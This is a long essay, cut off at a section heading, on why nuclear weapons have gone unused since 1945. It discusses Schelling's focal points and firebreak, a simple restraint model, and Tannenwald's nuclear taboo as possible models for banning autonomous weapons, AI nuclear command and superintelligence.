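# The nuclear taboo and the tradition of non-use as models for restraint on AI

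## The record of nuclear non-use and why it needs explaining

The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and another on Nagasaki three days later. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since. Political scientists call this record, and the expectations that now rest on it, the tradition of non-use. Many of them think a prohibition stronger than habit sustains it. They usually call this prohibition the nuclear taboo, and by their account leaders treat breaking it as close to unthinkable, whatever they might gain. The case interests people who want limits on artificial intelligence (AI) because governments built an enormously powerful weapon and then fought later wars without using it.

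A shortage of weapons does not explain the record of non-use. Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace institute SIPRI, estimates that they held 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 4,000 were deployed on missiles or with aircraft, and more than 2,000 were on high alert. In the 1980s the world total came close to 70,000.

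People at the time did not expect nuclear weapons to go unused. In 1960 the British scientist and novelist C. P. Snow called it a certainty that some of the bombs would go off within ten years. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald quotes his forecast in *The Nuclear Taboo*, her history of American restraint, and adds military historians' observation that a weapon that proves useful in one war rarely goes unused in the next. American officials did consider using nuclear weapons again. Burr and Kimball, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* seventy years after Hiroshima, describe several occasions, including one in 1954 when President Eisenhower considered using atomic bombs to break the Viet Minh siege of the French at Dien Bien Phu. In September 1969 White House aides drew up a plan for Vietnam that included nuclear strikes on two railway lines and three mountain passes. President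 Nixon decided against escalation a few weeks later.

The record alone is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose the chance of nuclear use had been 1% in every year since 1945, independently of the other years. The chance of getting through 81 such years without nuclear use is 0.99 to the power of 81, or about 44%. At 3% a year, it is about 8%. So the record counts against a very high yearly risk, but we can't tell from it whether something firmly held leaders back or the world got lucky. Tannenwald grants that luck played some part. John F. Kennedy apparently would have agreed, since he guessed that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had carried a one-in-three chance of nuclear war, a figure Bunn (2026) repeats in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, a lecture at Harvard. Going further requires looking at the occasions when a state could have used nuclear weapons and asking what stopped it.

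### Opponents who could not retaliate in kind

The standard explanation for why nuclear weapons have not been used in war since 1945 is deterrence, meaning restraint produced by fear of retaliation. Deterrence accounts well enough for the restraint of Washington and Moscow towards each other. It is much less convincing as an explanation when a nuclear-armed state is fighting, and perhaps losing to, an opponent without nuclear weapons.

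Nuclear states have been in that position many times. Most of these cases come from Tannenwald; the last two are more recent.

- **Korea, 1950–53.** The United States fought North Korea and then China, neither of which had nuclear weapons.
- **Vietnam.** The United States dropped conventional explosives equal to dozens of Hiroshima bombs, and still lost.
- **Afghanistan, 1979–89.** The Soviet Union withdrew rather than use nuclear weapons to avoid defeat.
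- **The Falklands, 1982.** Argentina seized the islands from Britain, which took them back with conventional forces.
- **The Gulf, 1991.** The United States fought Iraqi troops in open desert, where a small nuclear weapon would have killed few civilians.
- **Afghanistan from 2001 and Iraq from 2003.** The United States again faced opponents with no means of nuclear reply.
- **Ukraine, since 2022.** Russia has fought a non-nuclear neighbour for almost five years. According to Bunn, American agencies put the chance of Russian nuclear use at 50% if Ukraine's counteroffensive came to threaten Crimea.
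- **Iran, 2025 and 2026.** The United States and Israel, both nuclear-armed, attacked Iran in June 2025 and again from late February 2026, with conventional weapons only.

Several of the non-nuclear opponents on this list had nuclear-armed backers. The Soviet Union backed North Korea, China and North Vietnam, the United States backed the Afghan guerrillas in the 1980s, and three nuclear-armed members of NATO support Ukraine. Fear of retaliation could therefore partly explain non-use in each of those wars. In most of the remaining wars, the nuclear state had little need for nuclear weapons. Britain won the Falklands War without them, and the United States won the 1991 Gulf War without them. The United States did fail in Afghanistan, where no nuclear power openly backed the Taliban, but scattered guerrillas offer very few targets for a nuclear weapon. Few wars involve both an opponent with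 no nuclear protector and a target that only a nuclear weapon could destroy.

Iran may be the closest to such a case. *What a US nuclear strike on Iran's Pickaxe Mountain could look like* (Cook, 2026) describes an underground site that some estimates place as deep as 100 metres, probably beyond the reach of the largest American conventional bombs. The United States did not attack it in either round of fighting. In November 2026 the commentator Tucker Carlson said, without offering evidence, that a nuclear strike on Iran might be days away; the White House replied that Carlson had no insight into its military planning. The experts whom Cook interviewed thought a strike very unlikely and a terrible idea. Reid Pauly, a political scientist at Brown University, warned that a strike would push other countries to get nuclear weapons of their own, which is a self-interested reason for restraint unrelated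 to Iranian retaliation.

Deterrence therefore doesn't fully explain non-use, but a moral prohibition is only one possible explanation for the rest. Another is that nuclear weapons were militarily useless. Burr and Kimball note that American commanders in Korea looked for suitable targets and could not find practical ones.

Tannenwald also asks why nuclear weapons did not deter China from attacking American forces in Korea, Argentina from attacking Britain, or Iraq from firing on Israel. These governments may have expected the weapons to stay unused because they knew how strongly the world disapproved of them. Or they may have thought the stakes were too small for a nuclear response. Their decisions are consistent with either explanation.

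The political scientist John Mueller makes a more sweeping objection. He argues that industrial countries were already turning against major war, so nuclear weapons made no difference to the long peace between them. On that view, there is no special nuclear restraint to explain. Tannenwald answers that smaller wars continued, and that nuclear weapons went unused in them against opponents who could not retaliate with their own. That seems right, and it makes the wars discussed above stronger evidence of nuclear restraint than the absence of a third world war.

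### Tradition, convention, norm and taboo

If deterrence doesn't fully explain why nuclear weapons haven't been used, several other factors could explain the rest. People often use the terms for these factors interchangeably, but the pub example helps distinguish them.

The *tradition* of non-use is the record of no nuclear weapon being used in war since 1945, plus the expectation that this will continue. The term describes the pattern without explaining it, but people can still appeal to the tradition. During the 1964 election campaign, when Barry Goldwater and others called for nuclear weapons in Vietnam, President Johnson offered the length of the record as a reason to extend it: "For 19 perilous years no nation has loosed the atom against another."

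A *convention* is a rule that each party keeps because it expects the others to keep it. Suppose a pub regular with a knife is losing a fight to an unarmed opponent. The opponent has no knife to draw in return, but if the regular draws, others will draw in later fights, and the regular would rather drink in a pub where knives stay sheathed. The convention can hold even if nobody thinks drawing is wrong. The economist and bargaining theorist Thomas Schelling explained nuclear non-use along these lines, as a convention that grows stronger each time states keep it.

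A *norm* is a shared standard of what people may and may not do, which they believe is right and don't follow just out of habit. Here the regular leaves the knife alone because stabbing people is wrong and everybody in the room would think so. The difference between a norm and a convention is clearest after somebody breaks the rule. A regular who was only keeping a convention now has good reason to reach for a knife too, while one who holds the norm is appalled and may well help to throw the offender out.

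A *taboo* is a norm so strong that people treat breaking it as close to unthinkable. Someone losing a fight in a pub, for example, hardly considers using a knife, and the others there would be shocked if anyone suggested it. Tannenwald, who attributes nuclear non-use to a moral prohibition that people and governments built through politics, insists that the taboo is the belief about the behaviour, not the behaviour itself. So a record of unbroken non-use does not prove that a taboo exists.

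Some of the evidence fits this strict standard poorly. In April 1972 Nixon told Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, "I'd rather use a nuclear bomb. Have you got that ready?" Kissinger mumbled that this would be too much. He was treating the option as out of bounds, but the president was not.

Burr and Kimball use "taboo" more broadly, to cover moral, political, bureaucratic, military, practical and diplomatic obstacles. This definition fairly describes what a president faces, but it makes the claim that the taboo prevented nuclear use nearly true by definition, since almost anything that stopped a president would count. The word is more useful in its narrow sense, with the practical obstacles named separately.

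Public statements don't settle which of these is at work. *China and Russia release 'peace declaration' after Trump, Xi, Putin meeting* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the three presidents had reaffirmed that nobody should ever fight a nuclear war. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) pointed out that this repeated a vow Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev made in 1985. A leader could sign such a statement out of fear, out of conviction, or simply because previous leaders did.

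### What the nuclear norm forbids

A prohibition on a weapon can cover using it, possessing it, testing it or developing it. The norm behind the record since 1945 covers only use, and more exactly first use, which means being the first party to use a nuclear weapon. Tannenwald defines use as dropping or launching the weapon in any circumstances other than a test, so the norm does not cover threats, which nuclear states have often made.

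The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted in 2017 and in force since 2021, bans making, holding and using nuclear weapons under any circumstances. It had 75 full parties and 25 further signatories in September 2026, according to the Japanese disarmament campaigner Akira Kawasaki's *核兵器禁止条約の第1回再検討会議が開かれます* (2026). Together, these make up more than half the world's countries. But all nine nuclear-armed states have stayed out, as have the allies under American protection, as Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) reports. The older Non-Proliferation Treaty bars further members from acquiring nuclear weapons but leaves five recognised nuclear powers with theirs. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the ban treaty's first review conference that only total elimination can guarantee against future use, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear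 Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026).

*Testing* lies somewhere in between. The largest nuclear powers have kept a voluntary moratorium since the 1990s, and 179 countries have ratified the 1996 test-ban treaty. But after thirty years the treaty still has no legal force, and the United States, Russia and China refuse to ratify it. *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, describes the moratorium as now in doubt too. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) recounts that the United States and Russia threatened in late 2025 to start testing again.

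The nuclear-armed states accept hardly any restraint on developing nuclear weapons. Kristensen and Korda found that all nine strengthened their arsenals in 2025. That year the United States finished the first unit of a new bomb, the B61-13, with up to 24 times the yield of the one dropped on Hiroshima. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range arsenals expired in February 2026 with no replacement. None of this breaks the norm against use, which grew alongside the arsenals for much of the Cold War. The nuclear case is therefore an example of restraint on use, and this record doesn't show that states can agree not to build something.

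### Three prohibitions on AI

Campaigners already connect the two subjects. Asagiri (2026), in *From Nuclear Weapons to Artificial Intelligence, a New Test of Humanity’s Restraint*, describes a peace gathering in Assisi where disarmament advocates and technology specialists discussed what happens as decisions over human life pass from people to machines. Three possible prohibitions come up most often:

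- A ban on autonomous weapons would forbid the use of weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention.
- A rule for nuclear command, meaning the people, sensors, communications and procedures by which a state detects an attack and orders or withholds nuclear use, would keep the decision to launch in human hands.
- A ban on superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks, would forbid developing the thing at all.

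Autonomous weapons, AI in nuclear command and superintelligence may all lack an equivalent of Hiroshima, a single event that everybody saw and could name. Hiroshima showed what the weapon did to a city. It also gave the record of non-use a starting date, so in 1964 Lyndon Johnson could count nineteen years and expect voters to know what had happened at the start. A drone that picks its own target can leave the same crater as one with a human operator. Every nuclear-armed state is secretive about its command system, so outsiders might never learn that a machine had taken over part of the decision. Developers and governments could argue for years about whether a system was already superintelligent, and the event that settled the argument might come too late for anyone to act on it.

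## Schelling's account: how an unbroken record becomes a rule

To explain nuclear non-use, Thomas Schelling argued that enemies can settle on a rule without discussing it if the rule stands out clearly enough, and that each time they keep it they have more reason to keep it again. He arrived at the first idea through puzzles about meeting people and matching coins.

### Agreement without talk

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) imagined a husband and wife who lose each other in a department store without having arranged where to meet. It doesn't help the husband to decide where he would like to wait, because his wife is trying to guess where he will go, and she knows that he is guessing about her. They need a place so obvious that each can be sure the other finds it obvious too. Such a place is a *focal point*, an option that people converge on without agreement because it stands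 out to all of them, a quality usually called *salience*.

Schelling tried puzzles of this kind on a small and, he admitted, unscientific sample of people. When he asked them to match a partner by naming heads or tails, 36 said heads and 6 said tails. When he told them to meet somebody in New York City, without saying where or when, most picked the information booth at Grand Central Station and nearly all picked noon. (He was asking in New Haven, which may have helped the station.)

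Those players all wanted the same thing, which enemies don't, so Schelling changed the prizes. In one game, two players won money only if they matched, but heads paid player A $3 and player B $2, while tails paid them the other way round. Sixteen of the 22 A's chose heads, and so did 15 of the 22 B's, even though matching on tails would have paid them more. In another game, two commanders each drew a line on a map for their troops to occupy. Both wanted territory, but if their lines overlapped or left a gap, they would have to fight. Twenty-eight players drew the line exactly along a river. The other fifteen drew fourteen different lines, so almost any two of them would have had to fight.

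This is *tacit bargaining*, in which the parties cannot communicate fully, or at all, and have to guess at terms. Nobody argued for the river, and it may have given one commander much better land, but the other could not count on his enemy to choose any other line. Schelling concluded that a tacit agreement needs terms that differ from the alternatives in kind, since differences of degree give people nothing to converge on. The parties may also have to accept terms that favour one of them, because these may be the only terms both can find.

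Focal points matter even when people can talk. A negotiator who comes down from 60% to 50% can hold firm there, but one who comes down to 49% looks as if he will keep conceding.

### Why "none" is easier to settle on than "some"

Schelling's favourite military example was poison gas, which the armies of the Second World War had but did not use against each other in Europe. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had outlawed its use. In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling (1966) did not think this explained the restraint, since neither side could enforce the protocol except by threatening to use gas itself. The protocol offered both sides a rule they could keep if they chose to.

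The rule "no gas" needs no definition. The two sides might have tried to allow gas only against soldiers, only for defenders, or only after a warning, but each of these rules needs a definition, and enemies who can't negotiate may get only one try at guessing the same one. Several of these rules still make sense, and some might have been fairer than a complete ban.

The same goes for nuclear weapons. If a state may use ten, Schelling asked, why not eleven, or a hundred? If it may use them only when the situation is desperate, how desperate must it be? And if it may use one on a uniquely important bridge, somebody will soon find a second target that is almost as important. The pub in the previous section would face the same difficulty if it allowed only small knives.

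*Arms and Influence* adds some practical conditions. Each side has to be able to enforce the limit on its own troops, who may misjudge how close a village is but will know whether their shells are nuclear. The limit holds better if everybody would notice a violation. It also helps if the line already exists. During the Korean War, both sides could accept the Yalu River, which separates Korea from China, as a limit without anybody proposing it, whereas somebody would have had to propose a boundary some miles north of it.

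Schelling suggested a way to test this. Several people separately write out a limit on the use of nuclear weapons, in as much detail as they like, and win a prize if they all write the same one. He predicted that anyone who wrote an elaborate limit would match few of the others or none. In 1966 he invited readers to try it and called the results "usually suggestive", but he gave no figures, so he offers less evidence about nuclear weapons than about coins and rivers.

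Campaigners still rely on the same reasoning. A 2019 post on the blog Arms Control Wonk recommended the slogan "No Use" over "No First Use" because "No Use" is simple and hard to rebut, while "No First Use" is a point of military doctrine and invites the reply that Russia and Pakistan reject it.

### Why a small bomb gets no exemption

The obvious objection to a rule against all nuclear weapons is that they vary enormously. By the end of the 1950s the United States could make some with less explosive power than the largest conventional bombs, and some military planners thought any taboo should apply only to weapons on the scale of the Hiroshima bomb. On this view, using a small nuclear charge against a submarine far out at sea would not be so terrible.

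In his Nobel lecture in economics, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling (2005) recalled two answers to why even small nuclear weapons should be treated differently from conventional ones. One was instinctive: if you have to ask, you wouldn't understand. The other was that once a state has used a nuclear weapon of any size, there is no natural place to stop on the way up to the largest, so the line has to run between nuclear and conventional weapons, where everybody can see it. People sometimes compared this argument to a recovering alcoholic's reasons for refusing one little drink. Strategists called the divide the *firebreak*, after the cleared strip that keeps a forest fire from spreading. It is meant to stop a war from crossing from conventional to nuclear weapons by degrees.

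The firebreak argument counts especially against nuclear weapons that seem mild. The neutron bomb was a small nuclear device whose radiation could kill people at distances where its blast and heat were moderate, so it would damage buildings less. American officials argued over it in the early 1960s and again under President Carter, whose administration dropped it after an outcry. Opponents feared that commanders would be tempted to use it where they would never use an ordinary nuclear weapon, and that this would lead by small steps to the use of bigger weapons. Schelling thought the argument was valid but left open whether it should have been decisive.

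Opponents of peaceful nuclear explosions reasoned in much the same way. Engineers proposed to blast river beds in northern Russia, a canal to carry water around part of the Nile, and harbours in poor countries. Critics thought these projects would get the world used to nuclear explosions. In the 1970s somebody proposed setting off tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns to make steam for electricity. Schelling saw arms controllers and energy analysts unanimously dismiss the idea, and as far as he could tell nobody felt the need to give a reason. In 1960 he had already listed a big programme of "nuclear dynamite" among the things a government might do if it *wanted* to wear the distinction away.

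Not every strategist accepted that a small use would probably grow into a large one. In *Escalation and Nuclear Option*, a RAND memorandum, Bernard Brodie argued for lower estimates of the chance of uncontrolled escalation and treated the link between tactical nuclear weapons and escalation as a common belief that needed examining. Schelling himself pointed out a drawback of the firebreak. If everybody expects a war to get out of hand after the first nuclear explosion, leaders will be slower to order one, but if one happens anyway, both sides will be braced for rapid escalation, which could help to bring it about.

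### How keeping the rule strengthens it

The idea of a focal point explains where enemies might stop, but not why stopping there should get easier with practice. To explain that, Schelling relied on history, mostly on what American leaders said about the rule.

John Foster Dulles, President Eisenhower's secretary of state, hated the taboo on nuclear weapons. The State Department's *Use of United Kingdom Bases and Consultation with the United Kingdom* (1953), a memorandum of his talk with the British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, records that he thought it wrong to attach "the stigma of immorality" to any particular weapon. On 7 October 1953 he told the National Security Council that the government must somehow "remove the taboo from the use of these weapons". The minutes of the National Security Council (1953) show its members arguing at length that day over how to pay for defence without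 wrecking the economy. Nuclear weapons cost less than large armies, so the government had a financial reason to want them usable.

Officials then tried to abolish the distinction by declaration. The policy paper that the National Security Council (1953) adopted three weeks later described nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions". In March 1955 Eisenhower said that he saw no reason not to use them on strictly military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet or anything else". Schelling, who took these quotations from McGeorge Bundy's history *Danger and Survival*, agreed with Bundy that the bullet remark was more an exhortation than a decision. He observed that a tacit agreement cannot be torn up like an explicit one, because it exists in "potentially recalcitrant minds". Eisenhower's may have been one of them. Schelling took his willingness to negotiate a suspension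 of nuclear tests as a sign that the weapons' special status affected him too.

By the 1960s the tone had changed. In his *Remarks in Cadillac Square, Detroit* (1964), delivered on 7 September, President Johnson appealed to "19 peril-filled years" of restraint. He said that there was "no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon" and that using one would be "a political decision of the highest order". Schelling read this as treating past restraint as an investment to be protected. On Dulles's view a commander would ask whether a nuclear weapon was the best tool for the job, but on Johnson's view the answer hardly mattered, because using the weapon would also break nineteen years of accumulated restraint. Schelling had already argued in 1966 that those nineteen years were themselves part of the reason for continued restraint.

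Johnson was probably not quite as awed as that. NZPA-Reuter's *Nuclear Arms* reported that the speech opened his election campaign. Two days later he discussed tactics by telephone with his labour secretary, in a recording that the historian KC Johnson made available as *LBJ & Willard Wirtz, 9 Sept. 1964*. The president said that if the Democrats just kept talking about contaminated milk and two-headed babies, voters would know whom to be scared of. This makes the speech weaker evidence of what he felt, but it is decent evidence about the voters, because a politician who expects to win votes by defending a record must think that breaking it would lose them.

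Schelling's later cases include Israel in 1973, when Egyptian armies had crossed the Suez Canal and stood in open desert with no civilians nearby. He found the Soviet war in Afghanistan the most astonishing case. Few people in the 1950s would have expected Moscow to lose a war and behave throughout as if its nuclear weapons did not exist. Schelling never read or heard any public discussion that it might use them, and he inferred that the idea would not even have come up. Public silence is weak evidence for this, because the Soviet state was secretive.

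The spending in Europe is better evidence, because it cost both sides a great deal. From 1962 Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, pressed the NATO allies to build expensive conventional forces so that they would depend less on nuclear ones. Soviet officials denied throughout the decade that a war in Europe could stay non-nuclear, but their government bought large numbers of aircraft able to carry conventional bombs, a capability that would have been useless in a war that was bound to go nuclear. Schelling called this spending by both sides arms control, as real as if they had signed a treaty requiring it.

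Fear of retaliation could explain why both governments wanted to keep a war in Europe non-nuclear, and Schelling agreed that it explained restraint between the superpowers. But spending on conventional forces also encouraged restraint. Governments that expected non-use bought conventional forces, and were then less tempted to use nuclear weapons, because an army that can hold its ground without them has less to gain from using them.

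### The mechanism in numbers

Simple arithmetic helps show what this account depends on. The following model is an illustration and not Schelling's own, but it follows his remark in *The Strategy of Conflict* that a rule is protected in any single case by the risk that breaking it will destroy it.

Suppose a state would gain *b* by using a nuclear weapon. Let *p* be the chance that this breach ends the tradition, *V* the value of the tradition to that state, and *s* the sanction, meaning whatever punishment or disgrace the state would suffer. A state that simply counts costs refrains when

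*b* < *pV* + *s*

If *b* = 10, *V* = 100 and *s* = 0, the tipping point is at *p* = 0.1. A state that puts *p* at 0.2 expects to lose 20 from a breach, which is more than the gain of 10, so it refrains. A state that puts *p* at 0.05 expects to lose only 5, so it breaks the rule. The two states value the tradition equally and differ only in how likely they think a breach is to end it.

A longer record could raise all three terms on the right. Governments that have built their forces and alliances around non-use have more to lose if it ends, which raises *V*. A breach after many decades would contradict what everybody expected, whereas one in 1950 would have surprised few people, so *p* may rise. And *s* rises as more governments and voters come to regard a user as an outlaw. With invented figures:

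| Length of record | *V* | *p* | *s* | *pV* + *s* | A state with *b* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few years | 50 | 0.1 | 1 | 6 | breaks the rule |
| Several decades | 100 | 0.2 | 5 | 25 | refrains |

The least certain of these is *p*. A long record might instead make the tradition sturdy enough to survive one violation, in which case *p* falls over time. A calculating leader could then reason that one strike would do the taboo little lasting harm, and restraint would have to come mostly from the sanction. Schelling did not claim to know whether another nuclear attack would discredit the rule or renew the horror of Hiroshima.

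The model also shows why using a small bomb is a poor choice. A small bomb probably achieves less than a large one, so *b* is lower. But if other states classify weapons by kind, not size, *p* is about the same, and the state risks the whole tradition for a minor gain.

Dulles thought that the tradition limited America's freedom to act, so for him *V* was negative. With *V* = −50, *p* = 0.2 and *s* = 0, the right-hand side comes to −10, and a state would break the rule even if the strike itself did it slightly more harm than good. Schelling wrote in 1966 that if the United States had wanted to be free to use nuclear weapons whenever convenient, it would have had a strong case for using them in Korea without any military need, simply to stop a tradition from forming. Bundy's history suggests that when Dulles and Admiral Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, discussed atomic bombs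 for Dien Bien Phu in 1954, one attraction was that a strike there might make the weapons internationally acceptable.

*V* also measures only the tradition's value to the state that is deciding, and excludes the losses of every other country. A government that expects to fall within the week may not care what the rule would be worth in ten years, in which case its *V* is close to zero, however long the record is.

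### Keeping the tradition alive

Schelling warned in his Nobel lecture that the tradition is "not guaranteed to survive", partly because new nuclear states might not share it. India and Pakistan might learn caution from the Cold War, but one of them could also be tempted in a military emergency to experiment with limited use of the weapons, and nobody knows what would happen after that. He also worried that the United States weakens an attitude that has protected it for decades when it keeps advertising its need for new nuclear weapons and its readiness to use them.

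This was also his case for the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which the US Senate rejected in 1999. Supporters and opponents had argued about testing, but Schelling cared more about what the treaty would symbolize. If nearly 200 nations ratified a treaty against nuclear explosions, any state that later used a nuclear weapon would be conspicuously violating something they had all endorsed. He called this the most powerful argument he knew for the treaty and said he had never heard either side make it. He had held a version of this view since 1960, when he wrote that even extensive discussion of a test suspension would probably strengthen the line between nuclear and other weapons. By that reasoning, the American and Russian threats in late 2025 to resume testing weakened that line somewhat, whether or not any test follows.

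He offered no evidence that testing weakens the tradition, though, and there is some historical reason to doubt it. Nuclear states carried out roughly 2,000 tests between 1945 and the late 1990s, the same decades in which the tradition took hold. Some of those tests may even have helped it, since their fallout caused the fear of contaminated milk that Johnson wanted voters to think about. Explosions can get people used to nuclear weapons, as the opponents of nuclear canals feared, but they can also frighten people, and Schelling's theory doesn't predict which will happen.

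### What salience leaves unexplained

Salience explains well why rules allowing limited nuclear use failed. Nobody could have settled tacitly on weapons below a certain size, or on a certain number per war. It is much less clear that salience explains why the rule became "none". Players in Schelling's own prize game could also write "no limits at all", which is just as simple and needs no more definition. Dulles was in effect arguing for that answer, and precedent supported him, since armies had generally kept using weapons that worked.

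Salience also doesn't explain why the rule singled out nuclear weapons. A rule against bombing cities would have been just as simple to state. Schelling wrote in 1960 that atomic weapons were different because of "a powerful tradition that they are different". That may well have been true by then, but it can't explain how the tradition began, and Dulles was already complaining of a taboo in 1953, when the record was only eight years long. Schelling recalled that hardly anybody in 1950 argued against using the bomb in Korea because it would spoil a future tradition of non-use. So the record had started to grow before people valued it.

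Conspicuous lines did not always hold, either. The 38th parallel and the Yalu were the most conspicuous lines on the map of Korea, and armies crossed both in the first months of the war. China had a pressing reason to cross the Yalu, since American forces were about to take the whole of North Korea, so its *b* in the model was large. The nuclear line held through the same war, and Schelling believed the war strengthened it, but its greater visibility can hardly explain why it held.

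Schelling's theory could explain why nuclear weapons looked like a class apart by 1953, though he did not develop the explanation. He noticed that the obvious outcome of a negotiation often depends on who described the problem. A committee dividing up "dues" will find different shares natural from one dividing up "taxes", and much of the skill in bargaining lies in framing the problem beforehand. People may likewise have worked to make nuclear weapons look like a class apart. Schelling treated the worldwide revulsion against the weapons as a political fact and moved on. In 2005 he still listed the origin of the inhibition, and whether luck had played a part in it, among the questions worth examining. Tannenwald starts with the revulsion and asks who produced it.

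## Tannenwald's account: how nuclear weapons were made illegitimate

Most Americans did not feel this revulsion in 1945. Shortly after the war, about 86% of those surveyed approved of the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. By 1994, only slightly more than half did. *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald 2005) traces how attitudes to nuclear weapons changed and who changed them. Tannenwald's 1999 article examined whether the change affected what presidents did, and her 2007 book covers both questions.

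### A prohibition made of beliefs

Tannenwald defines the nuclear taboo as a de facto prohibition on the first use of nuclear weapons, one that holds in practice whether or not a law backs it. In her account the taboo consists of what people believe about non-use, so it could begin to form before there was a long record of non-use. She thinks this is roughly what happened, and Dulles's 1953 complaint about a taboo supports her.

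Anthropologists use the word "taboo" for a prohibition, usually on doing, saying or touching something, that protects a community from danger. The nuclear norm fits this definition in several ways. It forbids a dangerous act, and people expect awful consequences if anybody commits it. The line is also clear, since a state has either used a nuclear weapon or it hasn't.

In other ways the word "taboo" fits badly. Nuclear states own the weapons and train people to fire them, whereas a Hindu household that observes the taboo on beef does not keep beef at home. The legal prohibition is also incomplete. In 1996 the International Court of Justice found nuclear use generally unlawful, but could not decide whether it would be unlawful for a state whose survival was at stake. The 2017 ban treaty binds none of the nuclear states, which have accepted only partial limits, such as treaties that keep nuclear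 weapons out of whole regions. Tannenwald thinks these limits have a cumulative effect, because each adds a place where a government would have to defend a decision to use the weapons.

Sceptics ask how there can be a taboo on something that states actively prepare to do. Tannenwald answers that such prohibitions develop gradually, as people accept fewer exceptions, and that the exceptions for nuclear weapons have narrowed to something like last resort. This describes a strong norm, but not a taboo in the strict sense, where people hardly consider the act at all. Tannenwald herself says the prohibition is not yet fully robust. She calls it a taboo partly because leaders used the word themselves, but Dulles used it the way one might call a rule a superstition. His complaint shows that he felt constrained, not that he thought nuclear use unthinkable.

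The definition also leaves out threats. In a review of Tannenwald's book, the political scientist Carol Atkinson compared a nuclear state to someone in a dark alley who pulls back a coat to show a gun. Most people would obey even though no shot had been fired. If showing the gun this way counts as using it, states use nuclear weapons almost continually.

### Three things a norm can do

A norm's most obvious effect is to stop people from doing something they would otherwise do. Tannenwald calls this a *regulative* effect. The nuclear taboo has this effect on a president who wants to drop an atomic bomb on an enemy airfield but holds back because allies would be outraged. In the previous section's model, this is the sanction, *s*.

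A norm can also change how people categorise things and how they see themselves, which Tannenwald calls a *constitutive* effect. Once planners class nuclear weapons with chemical and biological weapons as "weapons of mass destruction", they stop thinking of a small nuclear weapon as a big conventional bomb. Governments can likewise come to believe that civilised states don't use such weapons. During the 1991 Gulf War, President Mitterrand of France rejected nuclear use as a resort to "barbarian methods". The model doesn't capture this effect well, because a leader who thinks this way never weighs the advantages of using nuclear weapons against the disadvantages.

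The third effect is *permissive* and usually unintended. A norm that concentrates disapproval on one weapon can make others look acceptable. In 1991 the American-led coalition attacked Iraqi troops with fuel-air explosives, a weapon whose blast military officials had likened to a small nuclear explosion. The coalition also wrecked Iraq's electricity and water supply, and large numbers of civilians later died of disease and shortages. Tannenwald suggests that people questioned these actions less because the coalition had avoided nuclear weapons. That may be so, but it's hard to show, because air forces killed civilians on an enormous scale before there was any nuclear taboo to distract attention from it.

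### Poison gas or a bigger bomb

After Hiroshima, people could class the atomic bomb with either of two familiar kinds of warfare, strategic bombing or poison gas. The American firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945 had killed 80,000 to 100,000 people, at least as many as died immediately at Hiroshima, and air force planners saw the new bomb as an additional weapon for the same job. Poison gas was Schelling's example of a weapon that both sides had held back. In June 1945 a group of atomic scientists had argued in the Franck report for alternatives to dropping the bomb on Japan, and had suggested that public opinion might come to rule out atomic weapons as it had ruled out gas.

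This possibility worried American officials. When news of deaths from radiation came out of Japan, the War Department and General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, worked to play down the evidence. Tannenwald thinks they feared that radiation would make the bomb seem like poison gas.

Tannenwald describes four ways nuclear weapons came to be seen as illegitimate, like poison gas: pressure from society, rival states' use of moral arguments against each other, the choices of individual leaders, and repeated non-use, which began as a habit and came to be seen as an obligation.

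### Pressure from protesters and non-nuclear states

In October 1949 citizens of Hiroshima broke the rules of the American occupation to hold the first rally that openly demanded the abolition of the bomb. The mass movement came after the American hydrogen bomb test of 1954. Tests were scattering fallout around the world, and by July 1953 scientists had found radioactive strontium-90 in animal bones and milk products.

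Protesters organised in Japan, Western Europe and North America. In the United States, the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy took out newspaper advertisements. In Britain, Canon John Collins of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament told a crowd of 5,000 in February 1958 that nuclear arms were perhaps "the supreme moral issue of our day". The Pugwash group brought together scientists from different countries, and the physician Albert Schweitzer made radio appeals against testing. From 1957 some protesters trespassed on weapons sites or sailed into testing zones.

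Tannenwald argues that the movement's main achievement was to change how people saw nuclear weapons, from mainly an explosive to something closer to a poison that kept harming people long after the blast and far away from it. In the mid-1950s, polls began to show that most Americans favoured a policy of no first use, well before most of their leaders considered one. The protesters had asked for disarmament, and Tannenwald acknowledged in a 2010 interview that there was almost none until the Cold War ended, but credited them with making it impossible to think of nuclear weapons as just another weapon.

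States without nuclear weapons worked mainly through the United Nations. The General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, called for eliminating atomic weapons and all others "adaptable to mass destruction". Vannevar Bush, the American engineer who had led wartime research, drafted that phrase and later recalled that he was thinking mainly of biological weapons. In 1948 a UN commission defined weapons of mass destruction and listed atomic explosives first. From 1961 the non-aligned countries, which belonged to neither Cold War bloc, had the votes to pass resolutions that called for a ban and equated nuclear use with crimes against humanity.

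The resolutions were not binding, but they forced the nuclear states to keep justifying themselves. The United States accepted its first legal limit on nuclear use in 1967, when it joined an arrangement proposed by Mexico to keep Latin America free of nuclear weapons. Internal documents show that American officials argued for concessions to the non-aligned states partly to help fend off a pledge never to use nuclear weapons first, which they considered worse.

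### A Soviet campaign and an American one

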